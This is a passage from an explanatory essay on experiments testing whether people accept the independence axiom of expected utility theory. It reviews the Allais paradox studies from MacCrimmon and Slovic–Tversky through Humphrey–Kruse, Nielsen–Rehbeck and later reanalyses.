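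The framing explanation fits more of the results than commitment does, since commitment doesn't explain the gap between ratings and choices. But if the argument works by redescribing the choice, a person may obey the axiom without having accepted it, so the final choices alone don't show whether people accept the axiom.

Some of the gap may also be due to chance, since the groups were small and made up of different people. People in the second study read both arguments while people in the first read one, so the amount of information differed along with the order. A better experiment would have varied one thing at a time. Some people could have read both arguments before choosing and others both after choosing, with each group compared with people who read only one.

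Mongin thinks the contradiction called for more experiments of this sort, comparing different ways of reflecting (alone or in company, with or without the experimenter present). But the second study had left Tversky and Slovic sceptical, and Tversky soon gave up experiments on whether choices are rational and turned to describing how people behave. His 1979 paper with Kahneman drew attention away from the earlier work. The historian of economics Wade Hands, whom Mongin cites, observes that Kahneman and Tversky left questions about how people ought to choose to the expected utility theorists.

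### Scoring rules from 0 to 10

MacCrimmon returned to the subject in 1979 with Stig Larsson. They recruited only 19 people but asked far more of each. The subjects first worked through a range of problems of two types. One type had the structure of Allais's problem, which produces a violation that economists call the common consequence effect.

The other type produces the common ratio effect, which comes from scaling down the chances of winning. Suppose the first choice is between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $150. The second divides both probabilities by four, which gives a 25% chance of $100 or a 20% chance of $150. Many people take the certain $100 and then the 20% chance of $150. With u(0) set to 0, the first choice implies

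u(100) > 0.80u(150),

and the second implies

0.25u(100) < 0.20u(150).

Multiplying the second line by four gives u(100) < 0.80u(150), which contradicts the first line. These choices also violate the independence axiom, because each option in the second pair is a one-in-four chance of getting the matching option in the first pair, and nothing otherwise.

After making their choices, the subjects scored a long list of rules from 0 (complete disagreement) to 10 (complete agreement). Earlier experimenters had offered reasons tailored to one problem, but MacCrimmon and Larsson wrote their rules as general instructions about how to choose, so that subjects could judge a principle without thinking of a particular prize. Some rules restated axioms, including several versions of independence. Others, such as a rule to prefer certainty in some circumstances, contradicted the axioms. The list also included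 weaker conditions that follow from the axioms, and rules about utility.

For both types of problem, the subjects agreed less on average with the rules from expected utility theory than with the rule of preferring certainty. But all the averages were rather high, at more than 5 out of 10. Mongin suspects that people tended to agree with whatever rule they read. If so, a score of 7 for independence wouldn't show much support for it, and someone who gave preferring certainty an 8 would hardly be rejecting independence.

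Comparing scores with choices should be more informative. For the common ratio problems, MacCrimmon and Larsson sorted the 19 subjects by how they had chosen:

| Choices in common ratio problems | Subjects | Which rules they scored higher on average |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely consistent with expected utility rules | 3 | Expected utility rules, very slightly |
| Partly consistent | 4 | – |
| Clearly inconsistent | 12 | The certainty rule, by a notable margin |

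The people who violated the theory tended to approve of a principle that supports the violation, which is roughly what Allais would have predicted. But the average for those who obeyed it covers only three people, so it is weak evidence of what such people think.

The common consequence problems complicated these findings. Ten of the 19 subjects chose in complete agreement with expected utility theory, yet on average these ten scored its rules below the rule of preferring certainty. As in Slovic and Tversky's second study, people obeyed the axiom while preferring the opposing principle. MacCrimmon and Larsson asked for scores only after the choices, so the order of the tasks can't fully explain the gap between choices and scores.

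A simpler explanation is that people can choose in line with the independence axiom without believing in it. A bold person might choose 1B and 2B every time because the larger prize attracts her, and first think about the axiom when she sees it on a list. Her choices would fit the theory without showing whether she accepts the axiom.

MacCrimmon and Larsson concluded that many careful and intelligent people "do seem to violate some axioms of expected utility theory, even upon reflection". "Even upon reflection" slightly overstates the result. Their subjects reflected on the rules after choosing and never chose again, so the experiment couldn't show whether reflection would have changed their choices. The scores do show that people who broke the axiom tended, when asked, to prefer a rule that permits breaking it.

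### Matching choices to rules, person by person

Mongin's main criticism is that none of the four sets of experiments properly separated subjects whose choices agreed with the rules they endorsed from those whose choices didn't. The experimenters needed to do this because they wanted to learn what rational people choose, which was Allais's question. MacCrimmon reported a shift towards the axiom but didn't count how many of the people who shifted had made their choices and reasons consistent. Slovic and Tversky didn't separate their subjects this way, and neither did Moskowitz. MacCrimmon and Larsson came nearest, because they set aside people who chose irregularly and compared the rest with their scores, but they compared only averages.

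Average scores don't show how many people preferred each rule. Suppose seven of ten people score the expected utility rule 8 and the certainty rule 7, while the other three score them 5 and 10. The certainty rule then has the higher average, 7.9 against 7.1, although seven of the ten people prefer the expected utility rule. MacCrimmon and Larsson's ten obedient subjects scored the certainty rule higher on average, so at least one of them must have preferred it, but the average can't show whether most did. Mongin remarks that reporting individual results would have been fairly easy with 19 people.

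Mongin proposes an experiment that combines the better parts of these designs. People would choose, score general rules, perhaps discuss them, and choose again. The experimenter would then keep only the people whose final choices agree with the rules they endorsed, and count how many side with Savage and how many with Allais. People who changed their choices to fit their rules have visibly tried to be consistent, but those whose choices fitted from the start may simply have repeated themselves. Mongin would therefore use different problems in the second round, so that people can't repeat an old answer and need some thought to apply the same rule.

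This would be a clear improvement, but it would not settle every case. People give high scores so freely that some will endorse both independence and the rule of preferring certainty. Any choice they make will agree with one rule and may break the other. The experimenter would have to point out the conflict and ask which rule they would give up, and that kind of confrontation made MacCrimmon's interviews hard to interpret.

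People may also be unable to report their reasons at all. Slovic and colleagues cite a paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who concluded from six experiments that people are unaware of the factors that affect their judgements. An executive who wrote that he valued certainty may not have known why he first chose 1A. But acceptance depends on whether he stands by that reason now, which he can do even if it played no part in his original choice. The doubt does mean that a match between choices and scores doesn't prove that the rule guided the choices.

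Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, list what an experimenter must observe to identify a mistake. The person must want their choices to follow the axiom, then violate it, and then decide what to do when shown the conflict. They fault the four early studies for collecting only part of this information, for asking about specific problems instead of the axiom in general, or for not tying payment to the answers. In their first study, for example, Slovic and Tversky presented people with an argument but never asked whether they had wanted to follow the axiom. In their second, they asked for opinions of the arguments and then for choices, but didn't ask anyone to resolve a mismatch between the two.

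Mongin knew of only one attempt at the kind of selection he recommends, in Vincent Eli's 2017 doctoral thesis. Among the subjects Eli identified as rational in this sense, more endorsed a rule based on certainty than a rule from expected utility theory. Mongin wants the result checked with a wider set of rules and compared with experiments in which people reflect only by making several choices in a row, with no argument to read.

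## Does the result hold with real money and more subjects?

Slovic and Tversky's first study had 29 subjects and no money at stake. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage’s axiom now?*, repeated its design with 147 people whose pay depended on their choices.

The subjects were volunteers from a laboratory pool at the University of Osnabrück in Germany, who took part online because of the pandemic lockdown. Each chose between two lotteries 30 times. Two of those choices formed an Allais problem, shown as a strip of 100 numbered tickets. Tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever lottery the subject chose, so under the sure-thing principle only the first 25 tickets should have mattered.

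As in the 1974 study, each person then saw their two answers and an argument against them. Those who had violated the principle, in either direction, saw Savage's argument, and those who had obeyed it saw Allais's. They also read on the screen that the argument was the view of some economists, that nobody had to follow it, and that there were no right or wrong answers. Then everyone made the two choices again.

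At the end, the computer randomly picked one of each person's 32 choices (the original 30 and the two repeats) and played out the chosen lottery. Subjects earned €13.05 on average, including €5 for taking part, so the lotteries paid about €8 per person, or roughly 25 cents per question. This gave people some reason to answer according to their preferences, but not a strong one, and the prizes were far smaller than the fortune that Allais thought a prudent person might refuse to risk.

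The other 28 problems came from six earlier studies and checked whether people choosing at home behaved like people in a laboratory. They provided 12 tests for known violations of expected utility theory, and the expected violation appeared in nine. It appeared in all six tests with prizes adjusted for inflation, but in only three of the six that used the original prizes.

### Who moved where

In the first round, 87 subjects conformed to the sure-thing principle and 60 violated it. The violations were split fairly evenly between the Allais pattern and the reverse pattern, so at this stage there was no systematic Allais effect to explain. The second round looked different:

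| First round | Argument read | Then conformed | Then Allais pattern | Then reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformed (87) | Allais's | 54 | 31 | 2 |
| Violated (60) | Savage's | 32 | 19 | 9 |
| All (147) | – | 86 | 50 | 11 |

The number of people who obeyed the principle only went from 87 to 86, but 65 people switched. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 (38%) switched to violating it, and 32 of the 60 who had violated it (53%) switched to obeying it. The total barely changed because the smaller group switched at a higher rate.

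That near-perfect balance is largely due to the starting proportions. If only 20 of 100 people conformed at first and people switched at the same rates, about 43 of the 80 violators would adopt the principle and about 8 of the 20 conformers would abandon it, so conformity would rise from 20 to about 55. If 90 conformed at first, about 34 of them would abandon the principle and only about 5 of the 10 violators would adopt it.

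Humphrey and Kruse conclude that "preaching", Gilboa's word for teaching people the theory, does not increase overall respect for the principle. Their data support this only for a population in which people who already obey the principle hear a case against it, as 87 of their subjects did. If those 87 had read nothing and kept their choices, conformity would have reached 119 out of 147, or 81%. The better test of whether explaining the axiom works is the other 60 subjects, who had violated it and then read Savage's argument for it. More than half of them changed their answers to fit it.

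As in Slovic and Tversky's 1974 study, violations remained common after people had read the arguments, but they were less common in Osnabrück. There, 34% of subjects ended with the Allais pattern, compared with 59% in 1974, and conformity was the most common outcome in both rounds. The ticket display may have contributed to this, because it made the shared part of the two lotteries easy to see from the start. Different prizes may also have mattered, since the Allais pattern is known to depend on the sums and probabilities used.

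The makeup of the violations did change. By the end, 50 people showed the Allais pattern and 11 showed the reverse pattern, an imbalance far too large to be due to chance. But 31 of those 50 had begun by obeying the principle and had read only Allais's argument. The other 19 had read Savage's argument, and 17 of them had shown the Allais pattern from the beginning. Those 17, or 12% of all subjects, are the most likely to have violated the principle intentionally.

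### Was Allais's argument more persuasive?

In Humphrey and Kruse's study, 31 people moved from conformity to the Allais pattern and 16 moved the other way. If movement in both directions were equally likely, a split this lopsided would have a probability of about 3%, according to a standard test for paired answers (McNemar's test).

The test shows that the Allais pattern became more common, but it doesn't show that one argument was more convincing than the other, because many more people read Allais's. If each argument had persuaded 40% of its readers, about 35 of the 87 conformers would have moved to the Allais pattern and only 13 to 17 people would have moved the other way, which is much the same imbalance as the one observed.

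A fairer comparison uses rates. Allais's argument converted 31 of 87 people, or 36%. For Savage's argument, the rate depends on how many people began with the Allais pattern. At least 33 did, since 17 kept it and 16 moved from it to conformity. The only others who could have were the nine violators who finished with the reverse pattern, but most of them had probably begun with that pattern, since nobody had given them a reason to adopt it. So between 33 and 42 people began with the Allais pattern, probably nearer 33, and Savage's argument converted between 38% and 48% of them.

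Savage's argument did better on that measure. But in groups of this size, even a gap of 48% to 36% would turn up by chance about one time in five if the two arguments were equally effective. The experiment therefore did not clearly show that either argument worked better.

The evidence that Allais's argument had an effect is clearer than the evidence that Savage's did, even though Savage's had the higher rate of switching. With two choices of two options each, a violator who changes just one answer, for any reason, ends up conforming, so a careless second answer looks the same as a conversion to Savage's view. A conformer who changes one answer at random is as likely to land on the reverse pattern as on the Allais pattern, but 31 went to the Allais pattern and only two to the reverse, which carelessness can't explain. The experiment had no group that made the choices twice with no argument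 in between, which would have shown how many violators come to conform without hearing one.

Early experimenters mostly overlooked the reverse pattern. Between 18 and 27 people began with it, and 16 of them (at least 59%) switched to conforming choices, so few seem to have been attached to their first choices. Humphrey and Kruse know of no argument for this pattern, and they suggest that people treat a violation as a mistake when no argument supports it. This is plausible, but the numbers would be the same if many of these people had first chosen more or less at random.

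### Agreeing to be polite

Some subjects may have switched only to please the experimenter. Humphrey and Kruse offer two reasons to think this did not drive their results.

Their main check compares the two groups. They reason that people who switched only to please would do so equally often whichever argument they read. But 53% of those who read Savage's argument adopted its conclusion, against 36% of those who read Allais's. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

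This rules out only the most extreme version of the worry, in which every switch is politeness and both groups are equally polite. If 30% of the people in each group switched out of politeness, that would account for 26 of the 31 switches to Allais's position and 18 of the 32 to Savage's, leaving 5 and 14 for real persuasion. The rates would still differ just as they did. The experimenters also didn't assign the arguments at random. People's first answers determined which argument they read, and those who had violated the principle may have been less sure of themselves and readier to take advice.

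The gap also depends heavily on the people who began with the reverse pattern. Without them, the comparison is again between 36% and a figure from 38% to 48%, and the difference is no longer clear. The check therefore provides little evidence about deference among the people at the centre of the dispute between Savage and Allais.

The second reason comes from Kruse's 2022 doctoral thesis. In one version of an experiment of this type, subjects read a single argument against their choices. In another, they read both arguments, whatever they had chosen. People were about equally willing to switch in the two versions. This is better evidence, because reading both sides doesn't obviously tell a person which choice to make. But both versions asked subjects the same question twice, which can itself suggest that the first answer was wrong.

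Paying people helps less than it might seem. Each question was worth only about 25 cents, and the difference between two lotteries a person likes almost equally was worth even less, so people gave up almost no money by agreeing with the economists on the screen.

Nielsen and Rehbeck regard their method as less exposed to this problem because no authority argues with the subject. They asked people to choose general rules and then showed them where their own choices broke those rules. Humphrey and Kruse reply that an authority's intervention is sometimes what one wants to study. Governments that "nudge" people towards certain choices often defend the practice by saying that people would, on reflection, agree that they had been making a mistake. An experiment in which an outsider supplies the argument resembles that situation. The reply is fair as far as policy goes, but it doesn't help establish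 whether people accept the axiom, since a nudge can change people's choices without their accepting it.

### The follow-up and the quarrel over method

Humphrey has found similar results outside the Allais problem. In 2022, he and F. C. Meickmann applied the same design to stationarity, the rule that a preference between two dated payments should not change when both are delayed by the same amount of time.

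In the 2024 article, Humphrey and Kruse also announced a follow-up on the common ratio effect. Their second article in *Theory and Decision*, "The normative force of Savage's axiom and the Allais paradoxes: More evidence", followed in 2025. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) write in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that, in both articles, Humphrey and Kruse find that people often keep choices that violate the axiom after reading an argument against them, and interpret such choices as reasonable in their context.

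In the 2025 article, Humphrey and Kruse also criticise Nielsen and Rehbeck's method, which let people revise their choices only if they had first selected an axiom and then violated it. The method leaves out anyone who declines the axiom, violates it, and would change nothing if given the chance, even though such a person clearly rejects the axiom. Humphrey and Kruse argue that this exclusion is unwarranted when the aim is to learn whether an axiom has normative force.

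Herweg and colleagues tested the objection with their own data, in which everyone could revise. They looked at the violations they could clearly classify as either mistakes or intentional. When they dropped the people who had not asked for the axiom at the outset, the intentional share fell by roughly 30 percentage points for each of the four axioms they studied. For branch independence, the axiom closest to the Allais problem, it fell from 91% to 63%. The restriction therefore greatly affects any estimate of how many violations are intentional. It is harmless if the question is only what people do when they find that they broke a rule they had asked for.

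The Osnabrück experiment has the opposite limitation. It let all subjects revise their choices but didn't require them to say whether they accepted the principle. Humphrey and Kruse defend using arguments about a particular problem because people can see how an abstract rule applies to the choice in front of them. They cite Gilboa's example of a person who sticks to his choice only because he didn't understand the explanation. Their experiment couldn't identify such a person either, because the questions after the second round covered subjects' age, gender and studies, but not the argument. We therefore don't know how many of the 17 people who kept the Allais pattern had understood Savage's argument.

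## When a choice conflicts with an axiom people asked for, which do they change?

Humphrey and Kruse argued with their subjects about the sure-thing principle without first asking whether they wanted to follow it. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked first. Their laboratory study had 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, who earned about $14 each for an hour's work. It had three parts:

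1. Subjects looked at abstract rules and decided, for each one, whether they wanted the rule to choose for them.
2. They made 33 choices between lotteries.
3. They saw each case in which their choices broke a rule they had selected. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

### Letting a rule choose

Six of the rules were axioms. Four of these, transitivity, first-order stochastic dominance, independence and branch independence, appeared in the first section. Consistency requires a person to choose the same way when the same problem comes up again. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires someone who picks a lottery from a set of three to pick it again when one of the other two is removed. Despite its name, it is unrelated to the independence axiom.

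Subjects saw the rules as pictures in which each coloured circle could stand for any lottery with prizes between $0 and $30. The picture for transitivity meant, in effect, that if a subject chose black over grey and grey over white, the experimenters would choose black over white for them. Some rules involved mixtures of lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck explained with a spinner wheel. The person gets the white lottery if the pointer stops in the white region and the black lottery if it stops in the black region.

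At the end of the session, a roll of dice picked one decision to determine the subject's payment. If the dice picked the decision about transitivity, the subject made the first two choices from a fresh set of lotteries. Subjects who had selected the rule then got the lottery it prescribed, while those who had not made the third choice themselves. The instructions told subjects to select only rules that would always be best for them, and the software made them wait 30 seconds before answering.

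Selecting a rule is therefore fairly good, but imperfect, evidence that a person likes it. Someone who finds decisions tiresome might select a rule that is right only most of the time, and someone who likes a rule but expects to follow it anyway has no strong reason to select it.

### The opposite rules

MacCrimmon and Larsson's subjects had given rather high scores to almost every rule. To measure this readiness to agree, Nielsen and Rehbeck paired each axiom with an opposite, called a control axiom. The control for transitivity says that a person who chooses black over grey and grey over white should choose white over black. The control for independence says that a person who prefers p to q should prefer the mixture containing q. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included six meaningless rules about unrelated lotteries, which made the pairs harder to notice. Subjects judged each rule separately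 and could select both an axiom and its opposite, or neither.

About 85% of subjects selected a typical axiom and about 10% a typical control. Dominance was the most popular axiom, at 90%, and the other five were between 82% and 85%. For independence, 83% selected the axiom and 14% selected its opposite. Sixty percent of subjects selected all six axioms, and 65% selected no control.

These numbers rule out blind agreement as the main explanation. They don't show that people would prefer independence to a sensible alternative, such as a rule that favours certainty, because the experiment didn't offer one. Herweg and colleagues report a related criticism, that the axioms may have looked better because they were shown beside absurd rules.

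The instructions may also have made subjects slightly more likely to select independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck introduced mixtures with a rule under which anyone who prefers black to grey also prefers black mixed with white to grey mixed with white, which is the independence axiom for one particular mixture. They then showed another rule that follows from independence and told subjects that "Many people would find this to be a desirable rule." The effect was probably small, since just as many subjects selected transitivity, which the instructions didn't recommend in this way.

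Subjects who had selected an axiom did not obey it more often than subjects who had not. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked questions that produced violations in earlier studies, so these rates don't measure how often people break the axioms in ordinary life. But the comparison is evidence against Friedman and Savage's argument that a person who accepts a principle probably follows it. It also means that a violation alone is very weak evidence that the person rejects the axiom.

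### What people did with 468 conflicts

One of the questions on irrelevant alternatives shows how a conflict could arise. Some subjects preferred a 40% chance of $6 to a 20% chance of $10, but chose the 20% chance of $10 when a 20% chance of $7 was added to the options. Nobody should want the added lottery, since the same odds of $10 are better, but it makes the $10 lottery look attractive by comparison.

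In the third part of the experiment, a subject whose choices conflicted with a rule they had asked for saw the rule and the two choices side by side, with a written explanation of how the rule would have determined the choices. The subject could change any of the three by clicking on it. The wording was neutral, and the instructions said that subjects did not have to make rules and choices agree. Each item had its own chance of being paid out, so a subject did not automatically lose money by leaving the conflict in place.

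Subjects who had selected an axiom broke it 468 times in all:

| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 1% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 5% |
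| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |

("Other" covers subjects who changed both the rule and the choices, or who changed their choices but still broke the rule.)

When people resolved a conflict by either changing their choices or giving up the axiom, but not both, they changed their choices about four times in five. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) examined 86 works that cite Nielsen and Rehbeck's study and found that 55 use it as evidence or motivation for treating violations as mistakes.

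However, the bottom row of the table is a poor guide to any particular axiom. Dominance accounted for 194 of the 468 conflicts, partly because the experiment tested it with four questions and branch independence with only one. When every axiom is weighted equally, people changed their choices in 57% of conflicts, dropped the axiom in 7% and changed neither in 31%. This average is more favourable to the axioms than the bottom row, but people changed their choices much less often when the conflict was with independence, the axiom at the centre of the dispute between Savage and Allais.

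### Independence

Of the people who asked for the independence axiom and then broke it, 47% left the conflict unresolved, 34% changed their choices, and 16% dropped the axiom.

The experiment tested independence with three questions. One was a small version of the common ratio problem that MacCrimmon and Larsson had used:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $10 for certain | $13.50 with probability 80% |
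| Second choice | $10 with probability 25% | $13.50 with probability 20% |

The chances in the second choice are a quarter of those in the first, so independence requires a person to choose the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. On this question, 37 subjects selected the axiom and then broke it. When they saw the conflict, 21 left it in place, 11 changed their choices to fit the axiom, four dropped the axiom, and one made a change that didn't remove the conflict.

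In another of the three questions, which had no certain prize, 11 of the 22 subjects who broke the axiom changed their choices to fit it. People may be more willing to correct themselves when no prize is certain, as Allais would have expected, but the groups are too small to establish this.

Branch independence is closer still to the Allais problem, and its row in the table seems to support Savage, with 12 of 22 subjects changing their choices and none dropping the axiom. But the single question behind that row also had no certain prize, which is what makes 1A attractive in Allais's problem, so it can't show what people do when they must choose between branch independence and certainty. One option gave a 10% chance of $2 and a 10% chance of $12, and the other gave a 10% chance of $8 and a 10% chance of $9. The rest of the time, both options paid nothing in one version and $15 in the other.

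Some of the people who left a conflict unresolved were probably tired. Subjects left 31% of conflicts alone the first time they could revise a given axiom and 40% the last time, a rise that could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, subjects had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves instead of using a rule. They selected more rules and so faced more conflicts. The share they left alone rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last, an increase too large to be due to chance.

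Others may have wanted to keep both the rule and their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument by Gilboa and two co-authors that a person can reasonably hold to a rule in general and make an exception in a particular case. The instructions told subjects that they might like both the rule and their choices. A person who keeps both on purpose has rejected independence as a universal requirement, because an axiom is supposed to hold in every case. But someone who was bored or confused would also have left both unchanged.

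### The online study

Nielsen and Rehbeck then ran a shorter online experiment with 500 college graduates in the United States. It focused on independence and used the same three questions. They simplified the revision screen and removed the easy option of doing nothing. Participants had to say whether they still wanted the rule, and whether they wanted their original choices or the ones the rule would make.

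This time 75% selected independence and 25% selected its opposite. The revisions were almost the same for both:

| Rule selected and then broken | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Its opposite | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

Someone who takes the certain $10 in the common ratio problem, and then the 25% chance of $10, has obeyed independence. To satisfy the opposite rule, this person has to switch one of those choices and so violate independence. Online participants who had selected the opposite rule made this kind of switch as readily as the others corrected real violations.

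So a changed choice does not by itself show that a person has recognised a mistake. Some people apparently change their choices to match whatever rule is on the screen, at least if they have selected it before. This is deference too, though a weaker form than agreeing with an economist.

The two rows mostly describe different sorts of people, so subtracting one from the other does not show that nobody really corrected a violation of independence. Participants who did badly on comprehension questions about the experiment were more likely to select the opposite rule, and confused people may be especially willing to defer to a rule. If so, the 31% in the second row overstates how often the people in the first row deferred to a rule without thinking.

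The laboratory study allows a better comparison because some subjects selected both an axiom and its opposite. Across all six axioms, these same subjects changed their choices to fit the axiom in 40% of conflicts, but to fit the opposite in only 19%. Nielsen and Rehbeck don't report this comparison for independence alone.

### Do more reflective people side with Savage?

The online participants also answered ten questions based on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses short problems designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. If violations of independence are mistakes that people correct when they think carefully, those who score well on these questions should be especially willing to change their choices to fit the axiom.

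Participants with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their choices (36%) as to drop the axiom (17%). Among those with above-average scores, the two rates did not clearly differ (27% and 30%). In a statistical model that also accounted for how well people understood the experiment, each additional correct answer lowered the odds of changing the choices rather than dropping the axiom by about 13%.

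This is probably the best evidence in the study for Allais's view. The people most inclined to question their first reaction were no more attached to the axiom than to their choices, even though all of them had asked for the axiom at the start. But this is a correlation, and high scorers may differ in other ways. They might, for instance, be more confident in their own choices and so less willing to change them to fit a rule.

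The response times are harder to interpret. People who changed their choices to fit the axiom made their first click after 28 seconds on average, against 41 seconds for those who dropped the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the faster group may have had a stronger preference for the axiom, since people tend to decide quickly when they have a clear favourite. But people who accept the rule's answer without checking it would also click quickly. A third possibility is that some people used the axiom as a tie-breaker, as one participant seems to have done. This participant commented that the choices in conflict with the rule had been the most troubling to make, and ended up switching all of them to what the rule would pick.

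### Counting people instead of conflicts

Bayle and colleagues reproduced the published numbers from the original data with Nielsen and Rehbeck's own code, but they objected to how the analysis counted conflicts.

The usual statistical tests assume that observations are independent, but in this experiment a single subject could supply many. If a subject who likes to resolve every conflict has ten of them, the ten revisions mostly reflect one person's habits, yet the original tests treated them much like revisions by ten people. This makes the results look more certain than they are and gives extra weight to subjects who selected many rules and broke them often, and to axioms with more questions.

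Bayle and colleagues therefore calculated one number for each person and each rule, the share of that person's violations that he or she removed by changing choices. If a is the share of questions on which the person first broke the rule, and b is the share after such revisions, the number is

(a − b) / a.

Suppose Ann breaks independence on all three questions and corrects one of them, while Ben breaks it once and corrects that. Ann has corrected 1/3 of her conflicts and Ben all of his, so the average rate per person is 67%. Pooling their conflicts instead gives two corrected out of four, or 50%. The new analysis also includes conflicts that people left unresolved, which the original comparison between axioms and controls had excluded.

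With this method, subjects as a group still revised more in favour of axioms than in favour of their opposites. When Bayle and colleagues looked at the axioms one at a time, however, the difference was clear for only two of them. The percentages below are the original ones, by conflict, with the number of conflicts in brackets:

| Axiom | Changed choices to fit the axiom | Changed choices to fit its opposite | Clear difference in the reanalysis? |
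|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 78% (63) | 14% (42) | Yes |
| Transitivity | 66% (41) | 0% (22) | Yes |
| Consistency | 79% (52) | 43% (7) | No |
| Branch independence | 55% (22) | 25% (8) | No |
| Independence | 34% (96) | 24% (29) | No |
| Dominance | 29% (194) | 44% (16) | No |

Some of the four negative results deserve more weight than others. For consistency and branch independence, so few people selected the opposite rule and then broke it that the test could hardly have found a difference. Bayle and colleagues make this point about consistency. The result for independence is much stronger, because the online study had hundreds of conflicts on each side and found no difference. Bayle and colleagues also found none when they reanalysed that study by person.

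The positive result for transitivity also has a weakness. Of the 41 conflicts, 32 came from a list of choices between one lottery and a rising series of certain sums. People broke transitivity there by switching back and forth as the sum rose, which looks like carelessness to almost anyone who sees it laid out. Nielsen and Rehbeck couldn't explain how to make such a list satisfy the opposite rule, so they left it out of the revisions for that rule. The comparison is therefore largely between corrections of an obvious slip on one task and revisions on other tasks. I expect people to accept transitivity on reflection, but this comparison supports that less clearly than it seems to.

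Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people in the United States, using a preregistered analysis. They tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom for which they thought the original result was most likely to hold up. The result held up but was much weaker. People who had selected the axiom and broken it removed an average of 21% of their violations by changing their choices, compared with 7% for those who had selected and broken its opposite. In the original laboratory data, the figures were 71% and 17%.

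Selection rates also came closer together. Of the participants, 78% selected the axiom and 51% selected its opposite, so at least 29% selected both. Many of these people can't have been thinking hard about what the rules meant. The axiom was still more popular, but a 78% selection rate is not very impressive when half the group selected a rule that required switching away from the lottery they had just chosen.

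### Rejected, or not understood?

Bayle and colleagues give two explanations for the lack of an effect on independence. In one passage they say that violations are better understood as a rejection of the axiom, which would make them intentional and fit the results of Slovic and Tversky and of Humphrey and Kruse. In another they suggest that independence is too complicated, so people who have broken it don't see that anything is wrong.

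The first evidence for complexity as an explanation is that subjects left more conflicts unresolved when the axiom's rule involved mixtures. They left between 41% and 49% of conflicts unresolved for the three axioms of this kind (dominance, independence and branch independence), compared with between 13% and 19% for the other three.

Dominance is especially revealing. Its four questions all worked like this one:

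| | $1.25 | $1.50 | $9 | $9.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominated option | 10% | – | 5% | 85% |
| Better option | 5% | 5% | – | 90% |

The better option gives at least as high a chance of reaching every prize level, but the dominated one can look attractive because it has two good prizes and only one bad one. Of the 59 subjects who chose the dominated option here after selecting the axiom, 27 left the conflict alone and 11 dropped the axiom. It is hard to believe that these 38 people knowingly preferred worse chances of winning money. Most of them must have failed to see that the option was worse, even with the explanation on the screen. If that can happen with the most popular axiom in the experiment, leaving a violation of independence unrevised is weak evidence that a subject rejects independence.

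The online study points the same way. Participants who understood the experiment better were less likely to leave a conflict standing.

People may also have missed the conflict with independence because the spinner wheel describes a lottery in two stages, while the actual questions showed only final probabilities. On the wheel, the pointer stops in a region and the person then plays that region's lottery. To see that a 20% chance of $13.50 is a mixture, a subject had to recognise it as a one-in-four chance of playing a lottery that pays $13.50 with probability 80%. Some may have missed this, and others may have followed the arithmetic but still felt that a two-stage lottery differs from a one-stage lottery with the same chances. As the first section explained, someone who holds that view can break the rule in these questions and keep independence.

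Complexity doesn't explain everything, though. In the laboratory, 83% selected independence and only 14% its opposite, so most subjects understood mixtures well enough to tell a sensible rule from a silly one. Confusion also doesn't obviously explain why people with high reflection scores dropped the axiom as often as they changed their choices. Subjects who dropped the axiom did so deliberately, which makes them the best candidates for intentional violation in either study. They dropped it in 16% of independence conflicts in the laboratory and 24% online. Some of them may still have been confused, since subjects also dropped dominance in 21% of conflicts.

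Research on complexity in other settings is suggestive but disputed. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to value lotteries and riskless payments described in the same way, such as 10% of $25 for certain instead of a 10% chance of $25. Typical anomalies of choice under risk appeared in both tasks, which suggests that people were struggling with the calculation. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, reply that the similarity came from the 75% of subjects who got comprehension questions wrong. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the pattern still appears among the remaining subjects if one looks at averages instead of medians. All three papers concern how people value lotteries, so they don't explain why people keep a choice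 after reading how it breaks a rule.

A more direct test is to make the reasoning easier and see whether the violations go away. In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa (2023) tested 1,164 subjects on five problems, including the common ratio problem, Ellsberg's urn and a problem of Allais's original type. They used two versions of each problem. In one, they presented it in the usual way. In the other, they told subjects what they would get if their choice turned out not to matter, and asked them to choose for the case in which it did. This is roughly what Savage did when he set aside tickets 12 to 100.

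In the common ratio problem and Ellsberg's, the new version cut violations by about half. That supports the complexity explanation for the kind of question where most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects had refused to change their answers. In the Allais problem the total hardly changed, because about as many people switched from obeying the principle to breaking it as switched the other way. The usual version of that problem already lined up the outcomes event by event, so violations were fairly rare and there was less room for improvement.

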